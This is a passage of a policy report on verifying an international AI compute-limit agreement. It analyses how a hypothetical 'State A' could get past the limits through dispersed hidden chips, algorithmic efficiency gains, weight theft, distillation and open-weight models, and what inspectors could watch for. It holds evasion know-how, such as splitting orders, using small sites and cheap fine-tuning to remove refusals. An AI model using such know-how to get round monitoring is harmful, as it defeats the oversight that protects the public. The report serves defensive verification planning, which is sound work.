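Covenant-72B has since weakened the point about quality. The argument about large companies still holds for commercial competition, but it applies less to cheating on an agreement. If law-abiding developers all stop at $10^{26}$ FLOP, a cheat doesn't need to beat an unrestricted frontier, and even an inefficient run might produce a model that nobody else is allowed to train.

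Rahman's simulation supports Kryś and colleagues on chips. A developer needs more chips to train a good model as it spreads the run more widely. The registration limit is part of the reason, and Rahman finds that the number rises much less if the sites can be larger. Without a limit, State A could use ten sites of 1,000 chips, each with cooling no more unusual than a supermarket's, and lose only about a third of its computing.

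Volunteer networks have to recruit openly, so inspectors could easily learn about them. But Kryś and colleagues warn that if a network has no central organiser, a government might have nobody it can order to shut it down.

### What to watch in State A

A site with 16 H100s draws about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home car chargers. A satellite search will not find such a site, and finding one would prove little. Inspectors have to look for what the sites have in common, mainly their equipment, staff and funding.

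The earlier limit of 6,400 unaccounted chips still applies, because 6,400 chips perform the same number of raw FLOP in 400 buildings as in one. But that limit assumed inspectors would find hidden chips within a year. If inspectors needed two years because the chips were dispersed, the limit would fall to about 3,500.

A reasonable goal would be a 90 per cent chance of detecting, within 90 days, that connected buyers had acquired 2,000 or more H100-equivalents that never reached a declared data centre. Two thousand would cost about $100 million, including servers and networking. Inspectors should add up small orders that share an owner, a funding source or a delivery agent, as banks do with split deposits. They should check orders for high-memory chips especially closely.

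Repairs would leave another sign. At the failure rate Meta reported, 10,000 chips would have about 1,750 faults a year. A resident team would deal with these in a single data centre, but with hundreds of sites, State A would have to send out technicians or accept a growing number of broken chips. Inspectors could look for maintenance contracts and groups of specialists whose work doesn't match any declared site.

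State A's government could keep its own banks and technicians quiet and pay for the chips through a ministry with secret accounts. It has much less control over foreign chip sellers, so the inspectors' arrangements with those sellers matter most.

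## Algorithmic shortcuts that reduce the computing needed

State A wouldn't need to hide so many chips if it could train the same model with fewer operations. Researchers keep finding ways to do this, and many publish their methods. With a good enough method, State A could train the model on its declared chips and stay below $10^{26}$ FLOP, without breaking any promise.

### How a smaller run reaches the same capability

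Analysts usually express the saving as a multiplier, the factor $a$ in the earlier formula for combined routes. If the multiplier is 3, a run of $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP achieves about as much as a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP with the old method.

Some of the gain comes from better model designs. The best-known example is the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM and is now used in nearly all language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

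Better data may matter more. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages, but they now filter the text, adjust the mixture and generate artificial text to teach particular skills. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter by the researcher Anson Ho, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the gap, though he isn't sure this fits the numbers. Good data is also expensive, so inspectors might want to look into a large purchase of it by an otherwise modest laboratory.

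A model can also make up for less training by using more computation on each answer. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, were roughly ten times more efficient to train, as measured on science and mathematics tests. On such tasks, a reasoning model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP might match an older kind of model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP, but it would need more computation for every answer.

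Barnett argues that if a model needs a great deal of inference to become dangerous, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. This is only partly reassuring for State A, because its agreement limits training but not inference. Inspectors checking for forbidden training would find no violation, even if the clusters were running that inference.

A new training paradigm could reduce the computing needed by far more. Scher and colleagues argue that much more efficient methods must exist because people learn from far less data than current models do. This is a reasonable argument that such methods are possible, but we can't infer from it whether anyone is close to finding one. They worry most that a breakthrough would come with little warning, whereas with steady progress everyone could at least see that the threshold was becoming obsolete.

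### Three estimates of the yearly gain

The most widely quoted estimate is that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and others, which covers 2012 to 2023. They began with a standard formula for a model's prediction error,

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the error that no amount of training removes. To represent better methods, they replaced $N$ and $D$ with "effective" values that grow at a constant rate each year, and estimated those rates from the results of real models. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out reasoning and other gains from post-training.

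Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a factor of 6. They used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ as

$$C = k \log F + b.$$

Here $k$ is the benefit of extra computing and $b$ is the quality of the methods. The estimate of $k$ comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6.

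The result is very sensitive to $k$. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher. For each score level on a public benchmark index, he identified the models that had reached it with the least computing so far and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was 57, which he rounds to 60. Estimates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 because some trend lines were fitted to only two or three models.

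| Yearly factor | Models from | Training covered | What the researchers tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Prediction error, given the size of the model and its data |
| 6 | Up to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Capability of the best models, leaving out distilled ones |
| 16 to 60 | 2023–2025 | Pre-training and post-training | Least computing used to reach a level that others had already reached |

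A critic in the comments on Scher's post thought that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the results. Scher removed them, and the average fell only to 44 while the median stayed at 16, so the critic withdrew that point. The results remain open to the objections that newer developers may train their models to do well on benchmarks and that reasoning models move some of the computing from training to use. The same critic still predicted that the computing needed to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall about 13-fold within a year. Scher's overall guess for the coming year is a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

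Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the goal is achievable, can often read how someone else reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. State A is a follower because it wants a capability that somebody had already reached with $10^{26}$ FLOP when the agreement began. The agreement also lets other members train much larger models if they declare them, so there will be stronger models to learn from. The catch-up estimate therefore fits State A better than the other two estimates. But part of that estimate comes from distillation, which is a separate route, and Scher's method tracks whichever developer in the world used the least computing, so State A would have to be as efficient as that developer to match the estimate.

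Other published figures are mostly at the low end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling prices of open models. Ho, who helped produce both the estimate of 3 and the upper figure of 6, now guesses 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He also acknowledges a criticism that one of his papers treated all developers' methods as equally good, an assumption that could have made its estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

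A factor of 10 seems a sensible basis for planning, provided analysts also check what happens at 3 and 60.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A single yearly factor also hides the fact that some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for a published estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured the main innovations of that period by removing them one at a time in small experiments, then used the literature to estimate the gains from others. Together, the innovations explained a less than 100-fold gain.

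Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. In the same experiments, according to Ho's newsletter, the advantage of a modern transformer over an LSTM grows from a factor of 6.3 at $10^{15}$ FLOP to 26 at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If the trend continues to $10^{23}$ FLOP, the total gain exceeds a factor of 20,000. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the change from LSTMs to transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training text.

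If this is right, State A can't keep cutting its computing needs by the same factor, because some of the methods behind the reduction will help less as its training run gets smaller.

If much of the measured progress came from applying a few good ideas at ever larger scale, a ban on larger training runs would slow that progress too. This might help MIRI's draft, but it wouldn't help State A's agreement, because its members can keep training larger models as long as they declare them.

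The evidence is thin, however. The experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ FLOP, so the conclusion about $10^{23}$ FLOP extrapolates by a factor of 100,000. Ho adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

### State A after two years

Suppose State A wants to finish a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in a year. With chips running at 40 per cent of full speed, it needs about 8,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how many it would need to train an equally capable model in a year if it started later, and when 16 chips would be enough. A 16-chip cluster is the largest that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored.

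| Yearly gain | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2,700 | 890 | 5.7 |
| 6× | 1,300 | 220 | 3.5 |
| 10× | 800 | 80 | 2.7 |
| 16× | 500 | 31 | 2.2 |
| 60× | 130 | 2 | 1.5 |

Even 890 chips would fit in a building that satellites can't reliably pick out. The bottom row is hard to believe, because two chips running for a year would do about $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly what it took to train Pluralis-8B, the small model that volunteers trained over the internet in 2026. A factor of 60 may describe a short period of catching up at particular benchmark levels, but compounding it for two years goes well beyond the evidence.

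All these figures depend on the gains reaching State A. It would have to learn the methods, obtain comparable data and employ people who can make both work. If it stayed a year behind the best practice elsewhere, it would have only one year's gain after two years. At a factor of 3 a year, it would then need 2,700 chips instead of 890. Analysts can look for signs of this lag in the models that State A's companies release, though a secret programme might be ahead of those models.

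Hardware also gets cheaper. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall by a factor of nearly 4 a year.

### AI systems that do AI research

People did most of the research behind these estimates, but AI systems are now taking over some of this kind of work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reviewed the evidence in 2026. Anthropic found that its models beat people at speeding up the training of another model when both had the same limited time. In an open-ended safety project lasting five to seven days, its models improved performance by 97 per cent, against 23 per cent for two human researchers. That comparison rests on only two people and comes from the company that makes the models.

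Outside measurements show more modest changes. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added code that would normally take very high effort on about 2 per cent of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later.

More research work doesn't necessarily make models improve faster. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models began a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, according to IFP. Under a simple forecast by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks would be automated by 2032. IFP thinks even full automation might only maintain the present rate of progress.

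Whether automated AI research could speed itself up depends largely on how much progress each increase in research effort produces. This is measured by $r$, defined so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by $2^r$. If $r$ is above 1, each improvement makes the AI researchers better or more numerous by enough that the next improvement comes sooner, whereas progress slows if $r$ is below 1. Published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1.

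Ho sees one error that makes those estimates too low and another that may make them too high. They assume that efficiency grows threefold a year, and his own guess of tenfold would raise $r$ several times over. But they may also count gains from larger training runs as gains from research effort. If so, AI researchers would soon need more chips to keep progress going. Ho thinks a self-sustaining loop is less likely than he used to, and gives about a 15 per cent chance to an extreme version in which efficiency rises 100,000-fold in a year. Better data might partly make up for the shortage of chips, but nobody knows by how much.

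An agreement could have problems even without such a loop. If AI systems doubled the pace of research, a tenfold yearly gain would become a hundredfold one, and the parties would have to review the threshold twice as often to keep the same margin.

### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit or control research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on distributed training and better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

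To enforce restrictions on algorithmic research, Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, checking where they work, and stationing auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Keeping track of those 5,000 staff is conceivable. A partial precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work.

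These measures would be best at revealing a large programme. If 50 well-known researchers in State A stopped publishing and changed employers in the same year, inspectors would have a reason to ask why. Interviews are less reliable. Suppose State A had 1,000 relevant researchers, 50 of them worked on a secret project, and each had a 10 per cent chance of giving it away when questioned. Inspectors would need about 460 interviews for a 90 per cent chance of learning about it. (The figures are invented, and a well-rehearsed group would do better than 10 per cent.)

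Inspectors can also look for the results of research. Under the MIRI draft, medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method in a declared run would be evidence of forbidden research. Checking for such methods seems more promising than interviews, although State A could use its best method only at a hidden site.

Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may be no more willing to open classified research programmes to inspectors than military data centres. Once AI systems could do the research, inspectors would also have to find out what those systems were working on by monitoring inference, which is harder than detecting a training run.

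The strongest objection to such a ban is that it would also restrict what other scientists may study and publish, and the line between a better medical model and a better general one is often unclear. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea", but consider them necessary to prevent superintelligence. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

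IFP prefers a conditional approach, in which governments would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, governments would encourage it to move people and chips into safety research or into applying existing models. This would do less damage if the fears prove wrong, but IFP leaves defining the thresholds to later work.

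### A threshold that falls on schedule

Since State A has made no promise about research, the objective for this route is the scheduled revision described earlier. In general, if the old capability takes $C$ FLOP today, efficiency grows by a factor of $g$ a year, and the next review is $\Delta$ years away, the threshold should be no higher than

$$T = \frac{C}{g^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C$ at $10^{26}$ FLOP, the first threshold would be:

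| Time between reviews | $g = 3$ | $g = 10$ | $g = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Six months | $5.8 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Three months | $7.6 \times 10^{25}$ | $5.6 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ |

Frequent reviews make the choice of $g$ less important. With a review every six months and a planning factor of 10, the threshold starts at $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If the true factor is 60, the threshold will be about 2.5 times too high by the time of the review. If the true factor is 3, it will be stricter than necessary by a factor of 1.8. Since State A only has to declare runs above the threshold, excessive strictness adds some paperwork and inspection. Under a ban, the same mistake would stop useful models, so the parties might reasonably choose a smaller margin.

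They should also re-estimate $C$ at each review. Dividing by 10 every year would lower the threshold to $10^{24}$ FLOP during the second year, which would be about 11 times lower than necessary if progress had really been threefold a year.

Capability tests can show when the parties need to review the threshold early. The parties would choose a set of tasks that a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP could perform when the agreement began. If any model trained with less compute than the current threshold passed, they would meet within 30 days. Testers should allow plenty of inference compute, since State A would. Testers would also need access to smaller models, so the parties could require notice of any training run above a tenth of the threshold. Another innovation as large as the transformer would use up a six-month margin of 3.2x at once, so waiting for the next scheduled review would be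 too late.

Benchmark trends could provide a second trigger. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also reported a speed-up in 38 per cent of cases where there was none. Such a signal should therefore start an investigation, and the threshold should stay the same until testers have confirmed the speed-up. Neither trigger would reveal an algorithm that State A had kept secret.

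The limit on unaccounted chips would also have to fall. The limit of 6,400 assumed a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. By the same reasoning, it would fall to 64 after two years of tenfold annual gains, or to about 700 if the gains were threefold. Chip accounting could perhaps meet a limit of 700 for newly made chips, but nobody has shown how to meet a limit of 64.

Daley expects governments to argue about when better training methods have made a threshold obsolete. He wants joint technical testing to begin before negotiating positions become fixed, and to run in much shorter cycles than the two decades scientists spent preparing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. The parties could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing that the threshold will drop on the scheduled date unless they all vote to keep it. A government that wanted a delay would then have to persuade the others instead of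 just withholding its consent.

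## Stolen, distilled and openly released models

Lowering the training threshold does not address models that State A gets ready-made. State A could steal the weights of a foreign model, train its own model on a foreign model's answers, or download a model that its developer has released. In each case somebody else has already done much of the work, often including the entire large training run.

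### Why a copied file is enough

Anyone who has the file of weights, a program to run it and enough chips gets the same answers as the developer. Barnett puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around 1 terabyte (TB), which fits on a single portable drive. The newest models can be larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026 that has 2.8 trillion weights. They take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits each, or 1.4 TB if compressed to 4 bits each.

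A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer 1 TB in a little over two hours. The warning times in earlier sections were based on the length of the training run, but copying a model doesn't require one.

Stolen weights don't include the training data, the training code or the developer's experience of what failed, so State A would have one good model but no quick way to make the next.

So whoever holds the weights has to provide most of the protection. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compares four ways of raising security at AI developers. The ratings in that comparison are the researchers' judgements.

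| Approach | Security achieved | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | Audits, inspections in person, break-in tests by government experts |
| Approval to sell to the federal government | Medium | Outside audits, regular scans for weaknesses |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Outside audits, regular scans for weaknesses |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | No common standard to check |

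They think the first approach has the best chance of keeping out a foreign state but would burden companies most. Practice in 2025 was closest to the last row. Some companies had made voluntary commitments, but Mitch and colleagues describe the companies' approaches as inconsistent and doubt that self-regulation is adequate under competitive pressure.

### What distillation transfers

A state that can't steal the weights can still learn from the model's answers. In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. State A would send the teacher a large number of questions, $x_i$, and save its answers, $y_i$. It would then adjust the student's weights, $\theta$, to reduce

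$$-\sum_i \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. The calculation is the same as in pre-training, but the text is much more useful because it shows a strong model working through problems State A chose.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two further uses. The teacher can grade the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning, or write tens of thousands of new tasks for the student to practise on.

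The training itself takes little compute. If State A collected 151 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, training a student with 500 billion weights on all of them would take about $4.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. That is less than half a per cent of State A's threshold, and 1,000 H100s could do it in 13 days. But the student must already be a capable model, because distillation replaces much of the post-training but little of the pre-training. State A would still need an open-weight model to start from or a large pre-training run of its own.

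Anthropic argues that export controls limit large-scale distillation because it requires advanced chips. On these figures, that is true of pre-training the student model but much less true of the distillation itself.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that when another company distils Claude models, their safeguards are lost but general reasoning transfers. It also says that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when few of the collected answers concern those subjects. This claim rests on Anthropic's own research.

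Some outside evidence points the other way. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks. The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the gap, because Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive questions and a model distilled from Anthropic's would seldom see answers to them. The institute tested the American models with such safeguards switched off, so it measured skills that an ordinary customer could hardly reach.

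Both could be right, because a student might reason better about everything and still lack a specialised skill that its teacher never displayed. But this explanation assumes that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies, and a model can also be weak at something because its developer didn't work on it. According to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026), however, Anthropic warned that another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, rivals its own Claude Mythos at hacking. Anthropic has also said that it has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. If both statements are correct, Z.ai probably didn't get the skill by copying Mythos.

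### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train on Claude. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and that OpenAI had sent a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee earlier that month. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*.

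By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. Its published totals are:

| Company | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | September 2026, covering May to July | More than 23 million |
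| Alibaba | September 2026, covering May to July | More than 151 million |

Alibaba's three-month total was about nine times the whole February total. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and collecting the replies as training data. One of those requests apparently came from a user linked to the Chinese army, who wanted to analyse surveillance footage and thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi.

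On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies traced the activity to late 2024 and listed which American models each company had targeted. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

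The companies have said little. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's complaint by late February. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June, when the state-run *Global Times* covered an earlier letter from Anthropic (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation.

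China's Ministry of Commerce has been more forthcoming. In July it rejected the charge as unsupported and said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. It added that Chinese models had appeared too soon after the American ones for distillation to explain them. Two months later the ministry threatened countermeasures and called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

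The point about timing is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Some independent researchers were also unconvinced in July, before Anthropic and OpenAI published their detailed accounts. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they saw no evidence for the claims, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

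OpenAI's account doesn't settle the question of Kimi K3 either. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI described about 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. But Moonshot had already announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Few requests came before that, and OpenAI doesn't say how many succeeded. Anthropic's figures for May to July are more relevant, because part of that period came before the release.

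Together, the reports are strong evidence that companies have tried to distil American models on a large scale. How much any particular model gained is still unclear, because the providers hold the logs and have a commercial interest in the answer, and the number of requests doesn't measure how much a student model learned.

### Signs in the query logs

These accounts are useful to an inspectorate because they show how the providers noticed the campaigns. Anthropic looked for huge volumes of repetitive requests about a few subjects that are valuable for training. Seemingly unrelated accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

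Counting requests from each account would have missed a lot:

| Activity | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's peak day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | Up to about 860 |
| Requests relayed by Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| The July spike at OpenAI, two days | 16,000 | More than 4,000 | About 2 |

An ordinary customer might send six requests a day, so the provider has to link the accounts first, much as cloud providers have to add up rentals with the same final owner. Linking them doesn't always show who is responsible. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and OpenAI isn't sure whether all its operators belonged to one group.

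Anthropic also reports that laboratories bought saved conversations from resellers. Such a buyer never contacts the provider, so it does not appear in the provider's logs.

### Open-weight models and further training

State A can download an open-weight model without deceiving anyone. What it gains depends on how far such models lag behind the best closed ones, and in 2026 that lag varied by skill. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored close to leading American models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but was well behind in mathematics and cyber work. Inspectors should track the lag separately for each ability that worries the parties, because a single figure in months would hide such differences.

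Kimi K3 came from Moonshot, a company smaller than the industry's giants. Fortune (2026) puts Moonshot's value at more than 20 billion dollars after a funding round in May, and its yearly revenue at just over 200 million.

This may already put State A at its second end point. At least two models had been trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP by April 2025, and an open-weight model that comes close to the leading models of mid-2026 is probably better than either of them. State A could then match an early run of that size by downloading the open-weight model. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP using today's methods would produce a stronger model, so the parties need to say which year's methods they mean.

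State A could also train the downloaded model further. The next table assumes a model with 500 billion weights and H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Further training | FLOP | H100-days |
|---|---|---|
| A billion tokens of examples, to change its behaviour | $3 \times 10^{21}$ | 87 |
| 151 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers | $4.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 13,000 |
| Reinforcement learning with a fifth of State A's threshold | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 580,000 |

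The compute in the first row might be enough to make the model stop refusing dangerous requests, and 100 H100s could supply it in less than a day. The compute in the last row would occupy 10,000 H100s for about two months, and chip accounting has a reasonable chance of exposing a cluster of that size.

It is harder to say how much ability the extra training adds. The estimate that early reasoning models were about ten times more efficient to train, at least in science and mathematics, suggests that the gain can be large. But current open-weight models have already had much of that training, so State A would be starting from models that already include much of the gain.

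### Recruitment and espionage

State A might instead seek the knowledge used to produce a model. Skilled staff know which data mixtures worked and which promising ideas failed at scale, and little of this appears in published papers. State A could also get this knowledge from stolen code or a few pages of notes, which would be far smaller than a file of weights.

Know-how raises the factor $a$ on every route that includes training. With tenfold yearly gains, closing a one-year lag would cut the hidden cluster State A needs after two years from 800 H100-equivalents to 80, so one well-chosen recruit could help more than a shipment of smuggled chips.

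Inspectors might notice when leading researchers move, but they are less likely to notice espionage. If State A's companies began using a method that a foreign laboratory had kept secret, an inspector could ask where it came from, but the companies could plausibly answer that they had discovered it independently.

A newer way to obtain know-how is to ask a model. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and reinforcement learning tasks, and to advance its research on model design. A provider looking only for distillation might mistake this for ordinary programming.

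### Copies that nobody can count

A stocktake of the kind inspectors use for chips can't reveal a stolen model, because the original is still in place.

Deletion is no easier to verify, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights and any one of them is enough to restore the model. If a run left 1,000 known copies and inspectors could confirm the deletion of each with 99.9 per cent reliability, the chance that all of them were gone would be 37 per cent. This calculation excludes unrecorded copies.

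Barnett points out that someone could recover weights through a side channel, meaning physical signals such as a chip's power use, without creating an entry even in a tamper-proof log. He adds that even close monitoring of the developer might start only after the weights had left.

If a developer shares a model's weights with a small group, authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, though they would struggle to prove that they had. After a public release and thousands of downloads, authorities could no longer contain the weights, and additional downloads would make little difference.

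### Objectives for copied models

The first objective is to verify that every company with a model above the threshold, in any country, protects its weights. Government experts could attack each company's systems and report whether they reached the weights. If 22 independent attempts in a row failed, inspectors could be 90 per cent confident that an attempt of that kind succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time.

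That isn't good enough when State A can choose its target. With ten holders and a 10 per cent chance of success against each, it would have a 65 per cent chance of stealing at least one model. To reduce that overall chance to 10 per cent, each holder would have to keep its own risk to about 1 per cent. Showing this by testing alone would take around 220 test attacks on each holder, all of them unsuccessful. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on audits of the security design and use test attacks to look for mistakes. Real spies may also be more skilled than the testers.

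A holder's government would probably welcome these checks if it feared theft by State A, but it would be a less reliable partner if it wanted an ally to have the model.

The second objective is prompt notice. Holders could have to report any suspected theft, including of code or training methods, to the inspectorate within three days. For distillation, the aim might be a 90 per cent chance of identifying any million-exchange campaign within a week. At Alibaba's peak rate, a campaign would pass a million exchanges in eight hours and reach about 20 million by the end of the week, more than the three companies in Anthropic's February report combined. Providers would therefore also need to restrict new accounts until they had verified the customer.

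Once the other parties are notified of a theft, they can no longer prevent it, but they can look for the chips that would run the copy. A standard model uses about two FLOP per weight for each token it produces. If the model has 500 billion weights and the chips run at 20 per cent of full speed, each H100 would produce about 200 tokens a second, enough to run four copies at 50 tokens a second each.

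| H100-equivalents | Copies running at once |
|---|---|
| 16, the largest unmonitored cluster in MIRI's draft | 64 |
| 6,400, the earlier limit on State A's unaccounted chips | 25,600 |
| 200,000, State A's declared chips | 800,000 |

The third objective is a bound on these chips. If the parties decided that 10,000 copies would be dangerous, the limit on unaccounted chips would have to fall from 6,400 to about 2,500. Inspectors would also have to check that the declared chips ran only approved models, perhaps by recomputing a random sample of their work. State A's agreement restricts only training, so it doesn't yet allow such checks, and the parties would have to add a rule against running stolen models.

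Such a rule would do little about open-weight models that everyone else may run. The parties would instead have to agree on tests and notice before a developer publishes the weights.

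## Ranking the routes and dividing the inspection effort

State A has twelve routes to choose from, and the inspectors don't have enough staff to cover them all equally. Listner and colleagues' grades for technical difficulty, time and cost suit states that would have to build most of what they need. State A already owns 200,000 H100-equivalents, so it is more like a nuclear-armed state that has promised not to add to its arsenal.

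### What makes a route attractive

Verification experts tried path analysis on that kind of state in 2014, at a workshop described by Allen, Dreicer and colleagues (2015), in *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification*. In the exercise, two invented states had each promised to deploy no more than 500 warheads. One way to cheat was to load reserve warheads onto reserve aircraft, both of which the treaty allowed, and so deploy 660. The group found the usual criteria broadly suitable, but several of them worked differently:

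- **Technical difficulty** mattered less, because a nuclear-armed state can already do almost everything on the list. Paths differed more in how many people and resources the state had to mobilise.
- **Cost** might not matter much either, since the national budget may already cover it.
- **Time** could count in either direction. A state might want extra warheads quickly, or it might prefer a slow build-up that nobody notices.
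- **Detection probability** was impossible to calculate, because the parties had not yet agreed on any inspections. Analysts could still work out where inspections would help most.

The same is true of State A. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would cost $500 million, at about $50,000 a chip including servers and networking, but State A's declared chips are already worth about $10 billion. The time needed varies much more, from two weeks on all the declared chips to ten months at the hidden site.

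AI also needs a separate estimate of the chance that a route works at all. A run spread over hundreds of sites might go unnoticed and still produce a poor model. If $s$ is the chance of technical success, $p$ the chance of detection, $G$ the gain from success and $L$ the loss from getting caught, State A can expect

$$s(1-p)G - pL.$$

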